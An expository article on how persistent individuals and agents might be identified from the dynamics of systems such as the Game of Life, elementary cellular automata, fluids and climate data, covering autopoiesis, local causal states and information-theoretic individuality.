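# Finding agents that nobody designed: how persistent entities can be identified within dynamical systems

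## What would it mean to find an agent that nobody put there?

A dynamical system is a set of possible states and a rule that gives the next state from the present one. The planets moving under gravity are an example. The rule may be deterministic, so that each state has exactly one successor, or random, so that each possible successor has a probability. Applying the rule repeatedly from a starting state produces a sequence of states called a run or a trajectory.

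The physical world that physicists describe in this way includes living things, yet the laws of physics contain no term for an organism. Researchers in artificial life, theoretical biology and AI have therefore asked whether a mathematical criterion could pick out organisms, or things like them, from the dynamics alone. In *Towards information based spatiotemporal patterns as a foundation for agent representation*, Biehl, Ikegami and Polani pose the problem with an imaginary model of the whole biosphere, including incoming radiation from the sun and outgoing radiation. From suitable starting conditions, the model ought to contain things that correspond to bacteria and foxes. But its variables would be the positions of particles or the strengths of fields, and none would be labelled "fox".

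### The Game of Life and the glider

Much of the work on this problem uses far smaller worlds, especially cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all update by the same rule, which depends only on nearby cells. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry *Cellular Automata* defines one by its grid, a finite set of states for each cell, a neighbourhood, and a function that determines a cell's next state from the states in its neighbourhood. John von Neumann built the first cellular automaton, with 29 states per cell, to study how a machine could copy itself.

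John Conway's Game of Life (1970) runs on a square grid whose cells have only two states, on and off. Each cell has eight neighbours, counting the diagonal ones. Dennett (1991) gives the whole rule in *Real Patterns*. If exactly two neighbours are on, the cell stays as it is. If exactly three are on, the cell is on at the next step, whatever its current state. Otherwise, it is off at the next step.

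The pattern Conway named the glider starts with five cells on in a three-by-three block: the middle cell of the top row, the right-hand cell of the middle row and all three cells of the bottom row. The rest of the board is off. At the first step, the top cell and the bottom left cell go off because each has only one neighbour on. The left-hand cell of the middle row and the cell just beneath the centre of the bottom row come on because each has exactly three. Each of the next three steps also turns two cells off and two cells on. After the fourth step, the original shape is back, one cell lower and one cell further to the right. On an otherwise empty board, this cycle repeats for ever. Conway later thought that on a screen the glider looked more like an ant walking. After eight steps, it contains none of the cells that made it up at the start.

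It is puzzling what sort of thing the glider is, because it adds nothing to the physics of the Life world. The rule and the starting configuration fix the state of every cell at every later step, so somebody can compute the future of the board cell by cell without the idea of a glider. Dennett points out that nothing moves at the level of cells, because cells are the only individuals there and they stay where they are.

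People who work with Life nevertheless count gliders, aim them and use them to make predictions. They can predict that after 400 steps a glider will be a hundred cells down and a hundred to the right of where it started. Getting the same answer by updating every cell of a board a thousand cells wide and a thousand high would take 400 million applications of the rule. The shortcut works only if nothing gets in the way, since a stray bit of debris can destroy a glider. A stationary pattern called the eater destroys an arriving glider in four steps and then returns to its own shape. Afterwards, Dennett remarks, there is one glider fewer in the world, and that fact about gliders can't be read from any single cell.

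Dennett holds that a real pattern exists in some data if the data can be described more briefly than by listing every dot. Steinhart's *Ontology in the Game of Life* uses set theory to make precise the idea that gliders exist on a higher level than cells, and McAllister's *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?* (2026) returns to the question of whether a pattern is real in a volume devoted to Dennett's real patterns. Compression is a permissive test for finding agents, though, because a board covered in regular stripes compresses very well, and few people would call the stripes one thing, let alone an agent.

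### Where the agent comes with the model

In much of computing this difficulty never comes up, because somebody has already specified what counts as the agent. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards, starts from a loop between an agent and its environment, which is everything outside the agent. Sutton and Barto describe this loop in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook. The agent receives some representation of the environment's state and selects an action, and one step later it receives a numerical reward and a new state.

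The boundary between agent and environment need not follow the surface of a body. Sutton and Barto usually count a robot's motors and sensors as part of the environment, on the working rule that whatever the agent cannot change arbitrarily lies outside it. They add that the boundary may differ with the purpose, and that choosing the states, actions and rewards determines where it lies. In one exercise, they ask whether a driver's actions are movements of the wheel and pedals, torques at the tyres, muscle twitches or choices of where to go, and whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one answer or the choice is free. An engineer can make a free choice to suit a task, but someone who has only a system's rule and a run of that system has no task to guide the choice.

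Agent-based models, which ecologists and social scientists use to simulate populations, also have their agents defined from the outset. *The ODD Protocol for Describing Agent-Based and Other Simulation Models* (Grimm, Railsback and colleagues, 2020) sets out a standard format for describing such models. One of its seven elements is a list of the types of entity in the model, such as spatial units and agents, with the variables that characterise each type. The population's behaviour may surprise the modeller, who nevertheless knows from the start which things are the agents.

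Digital organisms look like a harder case because they evolve. In Tierra, Thomas Ray's simulated world, small programs copy themselves inside a "soup" of about 60,000 bytes of computer memory. Ray (1995) explains in *Memory Allocation* that each creature occupies a block of the soup, where other creatures may read and execute its code but may not write. He compares this protection to a semi-permeable cell membrane. He wanted it because in other artificial worlds, such as cellular automata, structures pass through or destroy one another on contact. A creature grows its offspring in a second block. When the two divide, the parent loses the right to write in that block and the offspring gets its own instruction pointer. A creature's size is the size of its block, for example 80 instructions. So the content of Tierran programs could evolve in ways Ray had not planned, but the operating system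 determined each individual's boundary and when it was born.

The Game of Life has none of this built in, which is why some AI researchers study it. In *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, Krakovna and Kumar use the term "Cartesian boundary" for the line that reinforcement learning enforces between an agent and the rest of the world. They don't expect that anyone can enforce one around highly capable AI systems in general, and they think agents may emerge unexpectedly in systems where nobody designed that interface. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) raise a related worry about designed systems in *Discovering Agents*. They observe that modellers often assume, without much justification, which parts of a system are agents, and that a wrong model can lead to mistakes in the safety analysis. Both arguments are reasons to want a test for agents, but they are not evidence that an undesigned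 agent has already appeared.

### Entities, agents and evidence

Finding an agent that nobody designed involves three questions that people often treat as one. The first is which patterns are single entities. The second is which of those entities are agents, meaning that they also perceive and act, and can be described as pursuing a goal. The third is what evidence we would need to answer the first two.

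A rock is a single thing that lasts but does nothing, so asking what counts as an entity is different from asking what counts as an agent. Biehl and colleagues therefore want to define persistent patterns first, with a definition that covers rocks and crystals as well as bacteria and animals, and only then find a way to sort those patterns by whether they perceive, act and have goals.

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency*, agree that any definition of an agent must include individuality, and complain that most writers take it for granted. Their example of an arbitrary grouping is a table, pen, paper, computer and lamp, which make up a "workplace" only because somebody finds it convenient to treat them as one. If every agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, the observer would need another observer, and so on without end. They conclude that a genuine agent must define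 its own individuality, and they also require it to be an active source of what it does and to regulate its activity by some norm.

Barandiaran and colleagues disagree with the two-stage strategy on one point, however. They argue that an agent keeps itself distinct from its surroundings partly through what it does, so its individuality can't be established first and then ignored. The approach of Biehl and colleagues would let one test find all the entities in a run and leave the sorting for later, but if Barandiaran and colleagues are right, a test that works for rocks may draw the boundary of a bacterium in the wrong place.

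Evolutionary theory needs a way to identify individuals, even when nobody is asking whether they are agents. *Stochastic individual-bases models* (2026), a set of lecture notes on the mathematics of evolution, lists the driving forces that Darwin had already identified: individuals die and reproduce, and offspring inherit traits from their ancestors. Selection then results from interactions between individuals, such as competition for resources. All of this depends on knowing what an individual is. A death rate, for example, is the number of deaths divided by the number of individuals at risk, so nobody can calculate one on a Life board before deciding what counts as one individual and when it has ended. If a glider runs into some debris and two other patterns come out of the collision, the event could be described as one death and two births, one individual splitting, or merely some cells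 changing state, and the rule of Life is the same in each case.

In *The Information Theory of Individuality*, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) propose to detect individuals from measurements over time instead of assuming that they exist. In their view, a genuine individual carries information from its past into its future, whereas a spurious grouping does not. Applying this idea requires a way to measure information.

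### Information and intervention

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. If a variable X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of zero. Suppose that Ann and Ben watch the same toss of a fair coin from a distance and each write down the result, and that each gets it wrong one time in ten, independently of the other. Call Ann's note X, Ben's note Y and the coin Z. The mutual information between the notes is the number of bits that knowing one tells about the other:

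I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains about X, on average, once one knows Y. Ann's note on its own has an entropy of one bit. The two notes agree 82 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), which leaves about 0.68 bits of uncertainty about Ann's note for somebody who has seen Ben's. The notes therefore share about 0.32 bits.

Conditional mutual information is what two variables still share once one knows a third:

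I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z).

To somebody who has seen the coin, Ben's note gives no further information about Ann's, because the two make their mistakes independently. Two regions of a grid may share information because one influences the other, or only because both carry traces of a common past, and conditioning on that past can help separate the cases. Life is deterministic, so a single run from a known start has no entropy. To use these measures, a researcher has to imagine many runs with starting states drawn at random, and the number of bits may depend on how the researcher draws them.

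The other tool is intervention, which means setting part of a system to a chosen state from outside and then letting the rule continue. If we rub out Ann's note and write the opposite, Ben's note stays the same, despite the 0.32 bits of information they share. If we turn the coin over before Ann and Ben look at it, both notes will usually change. *Individuality from information and intervention* (Doubrovinski, 2026) describes an intervention in a cellular automaton as replacing the configuration at some moment with a modified one and continuing from there. For example, we can stop a Life run at step ten, flip a single cell, resume, and compare the new run with the old. The differences between the two runs show what the flipped cell affects, and they spread by at most one cell per step in each direction.

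Restarts of this kind can put a system in states it would never reach by itself. Some cellular automata have configurations, called Gardens of Eden, that can occur only as starting states, and an intervention may create one. This is a reason to choose alterations carefully, but it is hard to do without them. Doubrovinski proves that, on his definition of an individual, two systems can have identical runs and still contain different individuals, so even a perfect recording would not be enough to tell them apart. We also learn more about a glider by disturbing it. In *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life*, Beer divides the possible disturbances to a glider into those that destroy it and those it survives.

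## What makes a pattern keep itself going?

To sort disturbances into those that destroy a glider and those it survives, we need to know what has to remain for it to count as the same glider. The same question applies to living things, since a bacterium replaces its molecules throughout its life and is still the same bacterium.

In the 1970s, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela proposed defining life as autopoiesis, from the Greek for self-production. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that make components, and these components in turn keep the same network running. The network must also produce a boundary between itself and its surroundings. In a bacterium, the processes are chemical reactions. Some make the enzymes that other reactions need, and others make the lipids of the membrane, without which the mixture would diffuse away.

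Maturana and Varela distinguish a system's structure, which is its actual components and their relations at a given moment, from its organisation, which is the relations that must hold for the system to be what it is. The organisation can last while every component changes. Gaul (2025), in *Biological Organisation and Viability*, points out that the definition mentions neither reproduction nor evolution, because an individual must exist before it can be copied. The loop of dependence in the definition, in which each process in the network depends on other processes in the same network, is called operational closure.

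If all this were exact, it could be a criterion for finding living things from the dynamics alone. But people mostly debated it in words, and Gaul suspects they often disagreed because they meant different things by "process". Randall Beer, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, set out to make the idea precise by applying it to the glider, starting in 2004 with *Autopoiesis and cognition in the game of life*.

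### The glider as a network of processes

Beer treats the rule of Conway's Game of Life as a kind of chemistry, with on-cells and off-cells as the two kinds of molecule. Each process has nine ingredients (a cell and its eight neighbours) and one product, the middle cell's next state. There are four kinds of process, because a cell can come on, go off, stay on or stay off. Staying on counts as a process because the rule determines every cell's state afresh at each step.

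One process enables another if it produces one of the other's ingredients. In the first step from the glider's starting position described earlier, the cell just beneath the centre of its bottom row turns on. In the second step, this new cell is one of three on-neighbours that turn on the cell to its right, so the first process enables the second. If we follow all such links for four steps, the network closes on itself, returning us to the processes we started with, one cell lower and one cell to the right.

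In *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis*, Beer counts 22 cells in a glider: the five on-cells that most people would count and the 17 off-cells that touch them. The glider can't continue unless those 17 cells are off. Its top cell, for example, has one on-neighbour and should turn off at the first step. If a stray cell just above it were on, the top cell would have two on-neighbours and stay on, and the next shape would not be a glider.

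This margin of empty cells is also the boundary that Maturana and Varela's definition requires. Every neighbour of an on-cell is among the 22 cells, so nothing outside them can affect an on-cell in a single step; it must affect the margin first.

A process centred on a margin cell has some ingredients that belong to the surroundings, and its product may depend on them. Beer leaves those ingredients blank and calls the result a partial process, which allows one network to describe a glider in any surroundings. Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul present the full network, which has 352 processes and 5,912 links, in *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*. The glider has two forms, each with four orientations and two mirror images, and the resulting 16 shapes of 22 cells each give the 352 processes. Of these, 32 enable nothing else in the network and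 represent "waste" that the glider sheds as it moves.

### What a glider can survive

Maturana and Varela use the term "cognitive domain" for the set of interactions that a system can undergo without losing its organisation. The name is contentious because it makes every living thing cognitive, even those without a nervous system, and "domain of interactions" would do as well. Beer worked out a glider's complete cognitive domain for a single step.

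The 22 cells have 24 immediate neighbours, each either on or off, which gives 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, possible surroundings. Beer placed every one of them around each of the glider's two forms, left the rest of the board empty, ran the rule for one step and checked whether there was still a glider. Symmetry gave the results for the other 14 shapes. The form with three cells in a row, which Beer calls the wedge, survives 72,440 of the surroundings. The rocket, which follows one step later, survives 22,496. In both cases, more than 99.5 per cent of the surroundings destroy the glider.

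The survivable surroundings fall into six classes, according to what they do to the glider:

| Form | What happens at the next step | Number of surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Wedge | It becomes a rocket, as on an empty board | 8,320 |
| Wedge | It keeps its direction but remains a wedge | 21,112 |
| Wedge | It becomes a rocket and reverses direction | 8,192 |
| Wedge | It becomes a rocket of a different orientation and reverses direction | 34,816 |
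| Rocket | It becomes a wedge, as on an empty board | 15,456 |
| Rocket | It remains a rocket and turns onto another diagonal | 7,040 |

Under Beer's rule for identity, a later glider counts as the same one only if it lies entirely within the region that the earlier glider could have influenced in one step. A glider can therefore go back the way it came and still be the same glider. The effect of the surroundings depends on the glider's state. For example, all 21,112 surroundings that keep a glider in the wedge state would destroy a glider in the rocket state.

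Of the 72,440 cases that survived one step, only 4,458 survived a second when Beer let the surroundings develop under the rule as well, and 2,241 lasted beyond the tenth. Two gliders on an otherwise empty board cannot deflect each other, because every change of course requires on-cells in at least two separate places around the glider, and another glider touches it in only one. Each glider either breaks up or carries on as if it were alone. In *Bittorio revisited*, Beer (2019) also derived every possible joint history of a glider and its environment, but only for sufficiently small boards.

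The network of processes gives the same answers without trying every case. Each process specifies the states of some cells around it, so two processes can sit side by side only where their cells agree. Beer and colleagues describe an algorithm that uses this constraint to fit the processes together, and it recovers the 16 shapes of the glider. Merging the links between each pair of shapes into a single arrow then gives a diagram of the possible changes from one shape to another, identical to the one Beer had obtained by enumeration. The enumeration did not use the network, so this match is good evidence that the network captures everything a glider can do in one step.

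### Deriving the limits of survival

In most models of living things, the modeller decides what counts as death. A model cell might count as dead once the concentration of some chemical falls below a chosen level, even though the model's equations still work below it. The cyberneticist Ross Ashby was among the first to make this approach explicit. He described an organism as viable while certain essential variables stay within bounds. Beer and colleagues call such a limit an extrinsic viability constraint. They wanted an intrinsic one, which follows from the individual's own organisation.

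For the glider, the calculation covers 78 cells: the glider's own 22, the 24 around them and the 32 around those. The outermost ring is included because a moving glider moves into neighbouring cells, whose next state depends on cells further out. Beer and colleagues sort the 2⁷⁸ possible configurations into three sets. About 1.8 × 10¹⁴ have a glider in the middle that will still exist at the next step, and about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ have one that is about to disintegrate. The remaining 3 × 10²³ or so have no glider there.

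A glider survives in only about one in 786 of the configurations that contain one. This figure gives every configuration equal weight, but a Life board that has been running for a while is mostly empty, so the figure isn't a glider's chance of survival in an ordinary run.

The result is a problem for Ezequiel Di Paolo's proposal that an organism needs adaptivity as well as autopoiesis to have a point of view on its world. Adaptivity means that the organism distinguishes tendencies that take it towards the limits of its viability from those that take it away, and acts accordingly. A glider can't do this in general. It may survive in one situation and disintegrate in another even though the two are identical in the glider and the 24 cells around it, and differ only in the outermost ring, where nothing can affect the glider's present cells within one step.

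Gaul goes further, arguing that a limit derived from an organism's organisation already accounts for whatever the organism does to save itself, because the organisation makes those actions possible. The organism therefore can't steer away from that limit. This seems right for limits derived this way, but a glider still differs from a bacterium that swims towards food. Gaul accepts the difference and treats it as one of behaviour. Beer and colleagues also allow that an organism may benefit from responding to something that merely tends to accompany danger.

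Only something that can fall apart can have an intrinsic limit. A destroyed glider leaves behind ordinary cells that follow the same rule as before. Precariousness is the term for this vulnerability in enaction, the approach to cognition that grew out of Maturana and Varela's work. Beer and Di Paolo (2023), in *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, divide precariousness into three kinds of fragility, which they illustrate with the glider. Systemic fragility concerns the individual as a whole, processual fragility the processes that make it up, and thermodynamic fragility the physical conditions that keep it from running down.

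On their account, the three differ in which aspects of a system its definition builds in and which emerge and so need constant upkeep. If a modeller writes down a cell's metabolism as a fixed set of equations, the organisation is built in and can't disintegrate, so the modeller has to decide when the cell counts as dead. In Life, the glider emerges and can disintegrate, but the update rule is built in and works in every grid cell whether or not there is a glider. The reactions in a bacterium aren't guaranteed in this way, because most of them would become far too slow without enzymes that other reactions make.

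### Larger neighbourhoods and continuous space

All these results concern a pattern with five on-cells. Gaul's undergraduate thesis applies the method to Larger than Life, a family of cellular automata with neighbourhoods of any size. A cell comes on or stays on if the proportion of on-cells in its neighbourhood falls within a certain range. The Game of Life belongs to this family, with a radius of one cell. At a radius of five, each process has 121 ingredients. Larger than Life also contains moving patterns, called bugs, and Gaul works out the network of a radius-five bug that repeats every four steps. The network has 1,539 processes and 137,323 links.

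The method also works in reverse. Gaul starts from the organisation of a glider that moves in one direction, derives which rules in the family would support it, and finds exactly one, Conway's. The method fails for some blinkers, bars of cells that flip between horizontal and vertical, because the network doesn't contain enough information to reconstruct the whole margin. Gaul has to fill in the missing cells afterwards.

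The thesis then moves to RealLife, a family of Euclidean automata, in which a continuous plane replaces the grid. Each point is on or off, and its next state depends on how much of the area around it is on. Time still advances in steps. Marcus Pivato proved in 2007 that RealLife is the limit of Larger than Life as the neighbourhood takes in more and more cells.

A pattern in RealLife has infinitely many processes, so Gaul replaces the network with a function that takes any two processes and gives the dependency between them, if there is one. Gaul also treats two patterns as the same if they differ only on a set of points with zero area, because such a difference doesn't affect the rest of the pattern. With these changes, Gaul can define an individual's organisation and derive its cognitive domain and viability constraint much as before.

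The extension's mathematics is better established than its examples. The only finite patterns that anyone has proved to exist in RealLife are stationary ones like the block, which in Life is a square of four on-cells that never changes. Simulations at finer and finer resolution suggest that bugs exist there too, but no one has proved it. Gaul, in *Autopoiesis in RealLife Euclidean Automata*, adds that the mathematics for Lenia, where time is also continuous, would have to be invented from scratch.

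Scale is a problem even on a grid. The bug's network covers only the four shapes it takes when moving in one direction on an empty board. Gaul estimates that if damaged shapes that recover also belong to the individual, the number of shapes grows roughly exponentially with the area of the neighbourhood. Building such a network for a bacterium is much further off, since nobody has a complete list of its possible states, let alone of its possible surroundings.

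### Finding a closed network or recognising one

Beer's procedure starts with a glider, a pattern already known for decades, alone on an empty board and traces its processes. It does not find the glider by searching for closed networks. Gaul acknowledges this limitation, writing that a block "cannot be identified de novo in arbitrary universes". If every block broke up as soon as it formed, nothing in the run would show that it could have sustained itself. Someone who has seen a block persist can recognise others by their shape, including those about to be destroyed. Gaul also mentions a true search, which would generate networks at random and test each one for autopoiesis. It might find individuals that nobody had noticed, but Gaul regards it as impractical.

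Seeing a pattern clearly doesn't settle what its organisation is. A glider on an empty board passes through four shapes, and the processes in those shapes form a closed network. The full network of 16 shapes contains four such loops, one for each direction of travel. If debris turns a glider back, one individual has ended and another has begun on the smaller network, whereas a single individual has changed course on the larger one. The two networks therefore give different counts of deaths on the board. Gaul uses the larger network and says that the choice belongs to the community of observers.

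Repair raises a similar problem. If we switch off one cell of a block, the other three bring it back at the next step. Beer and colleagues treat any disruption of the organisation, even a brief one, as the end of the individual. They acknowledge that a rule allowing immediate recovery would change the boundary of viability, and that their constraint therefore still depends partly on the observer. The method can derive a great deal about an individual once somebody has specified what the individual is, but a test for undesigned entities was supposed to determine that itself.

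Closure is also easy to achieve. The undisturbed block has a closed network of 16 processes and 100 links, and Gaul counts it as autopoietic. This may seem too generous, since the block never changes and in that respect resembles a crystal. The atoms in a crystal hold one another in place but don't produce one another, so Maturana and Varela's definition would seem to exclude it. Beer's version of the definition doesn't separate holding in place from producing, because in Life a cell staying on is as much a product of the rule as a cell turning on.

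If closure were the only condition, an empty patch of board would count as an individual. Each off-cell stays off because too few of its neighbours are on, and the processes that keep the cells off enable one another. Gaul rules this out by requiring an individual to consist of on-cells and their margin. This requirement is sensible, but it is a stipulation about what to look for and doesn't follow from closure.

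The cognitive domain separates these cases better. A block in Life can survive a step in only one way, by staying exactly as it is. A rocket has two ways to survive and a wedge has four, and which one happens depends on the surroundings.

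## Can individuals be found by asking what predicts the future?

Beer's method needs a glider that somebody has already recognised. Other researchers start from a recording of the whole system and ask what in its past helps to predict its future. Rupe and Crutchfield (2018), in *Local Causal States and Discrete Coherent Structures*, ask this about every point in the recording and look for regions where the answer differs from the answer in the surroundings. Krakauer and colleagues ask it about a chosen set of variables, which they treat as an individual to the extent that its current state predicts its next one.

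### Labelling each cell by its future

Rupe and Crutchfield work in computational mechanics, which describes a process by the least information about its past needed to predict its future as well as possible. For example, a lamp might always be off the step after it is on, and have a 50% chance of being on the step after it is off. Only the last entry in a record of the lamp's past helps predict its future. All records ending in "on" give the same probabilities for everything that follows, and all records ending in "off" share a different set of probabilities. Each of these two groups of records is a causal state.

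This method doesn't work for a large grid, which has so many configurations that hardly any would recur in a recording. Rupe and Crutchfield therefore predict locally, relying on the limited number of cells that influence can travel per step in a cellular automaton. The past light cone of a cell at a given moment contains its present state and every earlier cell state that could have affected it. The future light cone contains every later cell state that it could affect. If each cell in a row looks only at its two immediate neighbours, both cones widen by one cell on each side per step. A past cone three steps deep then holds 16 cell states, and a future cone of the same depth holds 15.

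The procedure collects every past cone in the recording together with the future cone that followed it. Two past cones belong to the same local causal state if they give the same probabilities for what comes next:

P(future cone | past cone 1) = P(future cone | past cone 2).

Every cell at every step then gets the label of its local causal state. *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science* describes this state as the minimal sufficient statistic for predicting a point's future, so it keeps all the information from the past that helps predict that future and drops the rest.

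Rupe and Crutchfield treat a region as background, which they call a domain, if its labels repeat regularly in both space and time. A coherent structure is a connected region of other labels with background on either side. It persists if another such region follows it at the next step, no further away than influence can travel in one step. A structure can therefore move to different cells and still persist.

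### Particles in rule 54

Rupe and Crutchfield test the method on elementary cellular automata, in which each cell in a single row is either on or off, and its next state depends only on its current state and those of its two neighbours. Under rule 54, one of the 256 possible rules, a cell changes state if at least one of its neighbours is on and otherwise stays the same.

Suppose the row repeats the pattern off, off, off, on. Each on-cell has no neighbours that are on, so it stays on. The off-cells on either side of it come on, and the off-cell midway between two on-cells stays off. Now three cells in every four are on. At the next step, those three go off and the fourth comes on, which restores the original pattern, shifted by two cells. After four steps, the row is back in its starting state.

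The method gives this background eight labels, one for each of the four positions in each of the two patterns. Off-cells can have different labels because they have different futures. For example, in a row of three off-cells, the middle one will stay off at the next step, while the other two will turn on.

A row that starts at random soon settles into patches of this background and four kinds of particle. The α particle is large, stays still and repeats every four steps. The γ⁺ travels right and the γ⁻ travels left, each repeating every two steps, and both are hard to see by eye. Each is a shift in the background pattern, where one cell in four is on at one side of the particle and three in four are on at the other. When a γ⁺ meets a γ⁻, they form the fourth particle, β. Several of the labels from the two γs reappear in the β in the same arrangement, so Rupe and Crutchfield describe it as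 a bound state of the two.

This result can be compared with a catalogue of rule 54's particles that James Hanson and Crutchfield made in the 1990s, using a method that works from the rule itself. The local causal states are derived only from the recording, yet the eight background labels match the earlier analysis exactly. The two methods also largely agree about the particles, though not cell by cell. This is good evidence that a search with no template can find real structures, at least where the background is simple.

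Rule 18 is harder. A cell is on at the next step only if it is off now and exactly one of its neighbours is on. In the background, every second cell is off and the cells between can be either on or off, so the raw picture looks random. The method finds the hidden order, a checkerboard of two labels for "must be off" and "could be either". The only kind of particle is a slip in this alternation. These particles wander left and right at random, and two annihilate when they meet. But removing the background labels left more than the particles, and Rupe and Crutchfield could not yet explain why. They had to pick out the labels that were localised and lasting. For this they used past cones eight steps deep, each containing 81 cell states.

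The word "causal" can mislead here, because the labels come from how often one thing followed another, not from intervening on a cell to see what changes. The labels also identify only the kind of particle. Two α particles carry the same labels, so telling them apart requires following each through time. The test for persistence doesn't fully settle which particle is which either, since it requires only some non-background region nearby at the next step. So when two γs form a β, it is unclear how many particles died and how many were born, as it was when a glider ran into debris.

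### From cells to storms

Other groups had already applied local causal states to fluids, using a filter that scores each point by how rare its label is. In *A Physics-Based Approach to Unsupervised Discovery of Coherent Structures in Spatiotemporal Systems*, Rupe, Crutchfield and colleagues (2017) object that such a filter can miss structures and report false ones. On rule 54, the filter detects that something differs from the background but cannot tell the four particles apart. They propose applying the full analysis to fluids and eventually to climate data.

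Measured values in a fluid never repeat exactly, so there are no repeated cones to count. *DisCo* (Rupe, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) therefore first sorts similar past cones into clusters and does the same with future cones. It then counts how often each past cluster leads to each future cluster, and merges past clusters when a statistical test finds no significant difference between their futures.

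In a simulation of two-dimensional turbulence, this procedure marked out vortices against a single background. Two specialised methods both find some of these vortices, only one of the methods finds others, and neither finds the rest. The results were more mixed on a ten-day sequence of Jupiter's clouds filmed by the Cassini spacecraft. The procedure identified a chain of smaller vortices well, but the Great Red Spot less cleanly.

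On simulated climate data, Rupe and colleagues saw signs of cyclones but could not yet mark out individual storms. They had used only water vapour, and light cones three time steps deep, too short to capture much of a hurricane's rotation. Even so, extracting the light cones turned 580 gigabytes of data into 89.5 terabytes, which 1,024 nodes of a supercomputer processed in 6.6 minutes. Four years later, in *Unsupervised Discovery of Extreme Weather Events Using Universal Representations of Emergent Organization*, Rupe, Kashinath and colleagues (2023) detected and tracked hurricanes and atmospheric rivers, which are long bands of moist air, in high-resolution climate data. They also found unfamiliar structures associated with extreme rainfall.

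The accuracy of these labels is hard to judge because there is no generally accepted rigorous definition of a vortex. The labels depend on the settings, though not on where an observer places the coordinate axes. In the 2019 study, nearly every choice of settings gave a physically sensible division of the flow, in finer or coarser detail. To isolate the vortices, the researchers reduced the number of clusters and ignored the direction of spin. They had expected density-based clustering to work best, but it never isolated the vortices, and a simpler method did. Nobody gave the program a picture of a vortex, but the researchers used their knowledge of what vortices look like to judge which version had worked.

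### Why a vortex passes

A vortex meets every part of the definition of a coherent structure. It occupies a limited region, it outlasts the smaller movements around it, and knowing the recent flow inside it leads to a different prediction than knowing only the recent flow outside. None of this requires the vortex to sense anything, act, or do better in some conditions than others. The γ particles of rule 54 also meet the definition, although each is only a place where two stretches of background fail to line up.

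The definition can also exclude living things, because it counts only exceptions to a regular pattern as coherent structures. A crystal that fills the whole region is background. A sheet of identical living cells pulsing in step would be background too, and the method would pick out only the flaws in it. An organism therefore counts as a coherent structure only if its surroundings are regular and it is not surrounded by copies of itself.

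### Does the system predict itself?

Krakauer and colleagues begin with biology, where boundaries such as membranes don't always help identify individuals. Most worker ants never reproduce, yet their colony persists and adapts. A virus needs its host's machinery to copy itself, but keeps an identity distinct from the host. Krakauer and colleagues treat individuality as a matter of degree and allow it at several levels at once, so a cell, an animal and a colony might all qualify.

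They divide the variables of a system into a candidate individual S and its environment E, which is everything else. Let Sₜ and Eₜ be their states now and Sₜ₊₁ the state of S one step later. Together, the two present states provide I(Sₜ, Eₜ; Sₜ₊₁) bits about the next state of S. This total can be divided in two ways, depending on whether S or E gets the credit first:

I(Sₜ, Eₜ; Sₜ₊₁) = I(Sₜ₊₁; Sₜ) + I(Sₜ₊₁; Eₜ | Sₜ)

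I(Sₜ, Eₜ; Sₜ₊₁) = I(Sₜ₊₁; Eₜ) + I(Sₜ₊₁; Sₜ | Eₜ).

Three of the four terms on the right give the kinds of individual. Organismal individuality, A\*, is I(Sₜ₊₁; Sₜ), the information that S gives about its own next state. Colonial individuality, A, is I(Sₜ₊₁; Sₜ | Eₜ), the information that S adds about its next state once the current environment is known. Environmental determination, nC, is I(Sₜ₊₁; Eₜ | Sₜ), the information that the environment adds about the next state of S once the current state of S is known.

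If nC is zero, S is informationally closed. The environment may still act on S, as long as S already contains enough information to predict the effect. Krakauer and colleagues prove in the 2014 preprint that closure also means the earlier states of S don't improve predictions of its future made from its present state. Any influence of the past that bypasses the present state of S has to pass through the environment. For example, an animal that follows its own scent trail home is using a record of its past stored on the ground.

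### Four systems of one bit

The smallest possible examples, in which S and E are each a single bit, show what these measures capture. Each bit is on or off with equal probability, and in the first three cases in the table, their present values are independent. XOR, short for "exclusive or", means that S will be on if exactly one of the two bits is on now.

| How S gets its next value | S alone (A\*) | E, once S is known (nC) | E alone | S, once E is known (A) |
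|---|---|---|---|---|
| S copies itself and E is independent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| S copies E | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| S becomes S XOR E | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| S copies itself and always equals E | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The total is one bit in every row. With either way of dividing the total, the bit comes from S when S copies itself and from E when S copies E.

XOR works like a stairway lamp with a switch at each end. We need to know the positions of both switches to work out whether the lamp is on. Similarly, S and E each give zero bits about the next value of S on their own, but whichever we learn second provides the whole bit. This information is synergistic, meaning that it exists only in the combination of the two.

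When S copies itself and always equals E, either one is enough to predict S's next state, and the other adds nothing. The first way of dividing the total attributes it to S, and the second attributes it to E. More recordings could not decide between them, because the recordings would be the same if S were copying E. An intervention can tell the two possibilities apart if we change E alone and see whether S follows.

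Krakauer and colleagues deal with this ambiguity by splitting the total into four parts: information unique to S, information unique to E, shared information and synergistic information. Each row of the table is a pure case of one of these. In general,

A\* = shared + unique to S

A = synergistic + unique to S

nC = synergistic + unique to E.

The split makes the measures easier to interpret, but researchers have proposed several formulas for the four parts and still disagree about which is right. The split also shows that A and nC overlap. In the XOR case, both equal one bit, so S is both as colonial and as dependent on its environment as it can be.

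The difference A\* − A equals the shared information minus the synergistic information. It is −1 for XOR and +1 when S always equals E. According to the 2014 preprint, this difference should be high in communities of organisms, which form synergistic relationships with their environments, but the XOR case shows that pure synergy makes it as low as possible. In the 2020 journal version, a high A is the sign of a colony, and A\* − A now measures the extent to which a system carries information about its environment within itself instead of getting it through continuing interaction.

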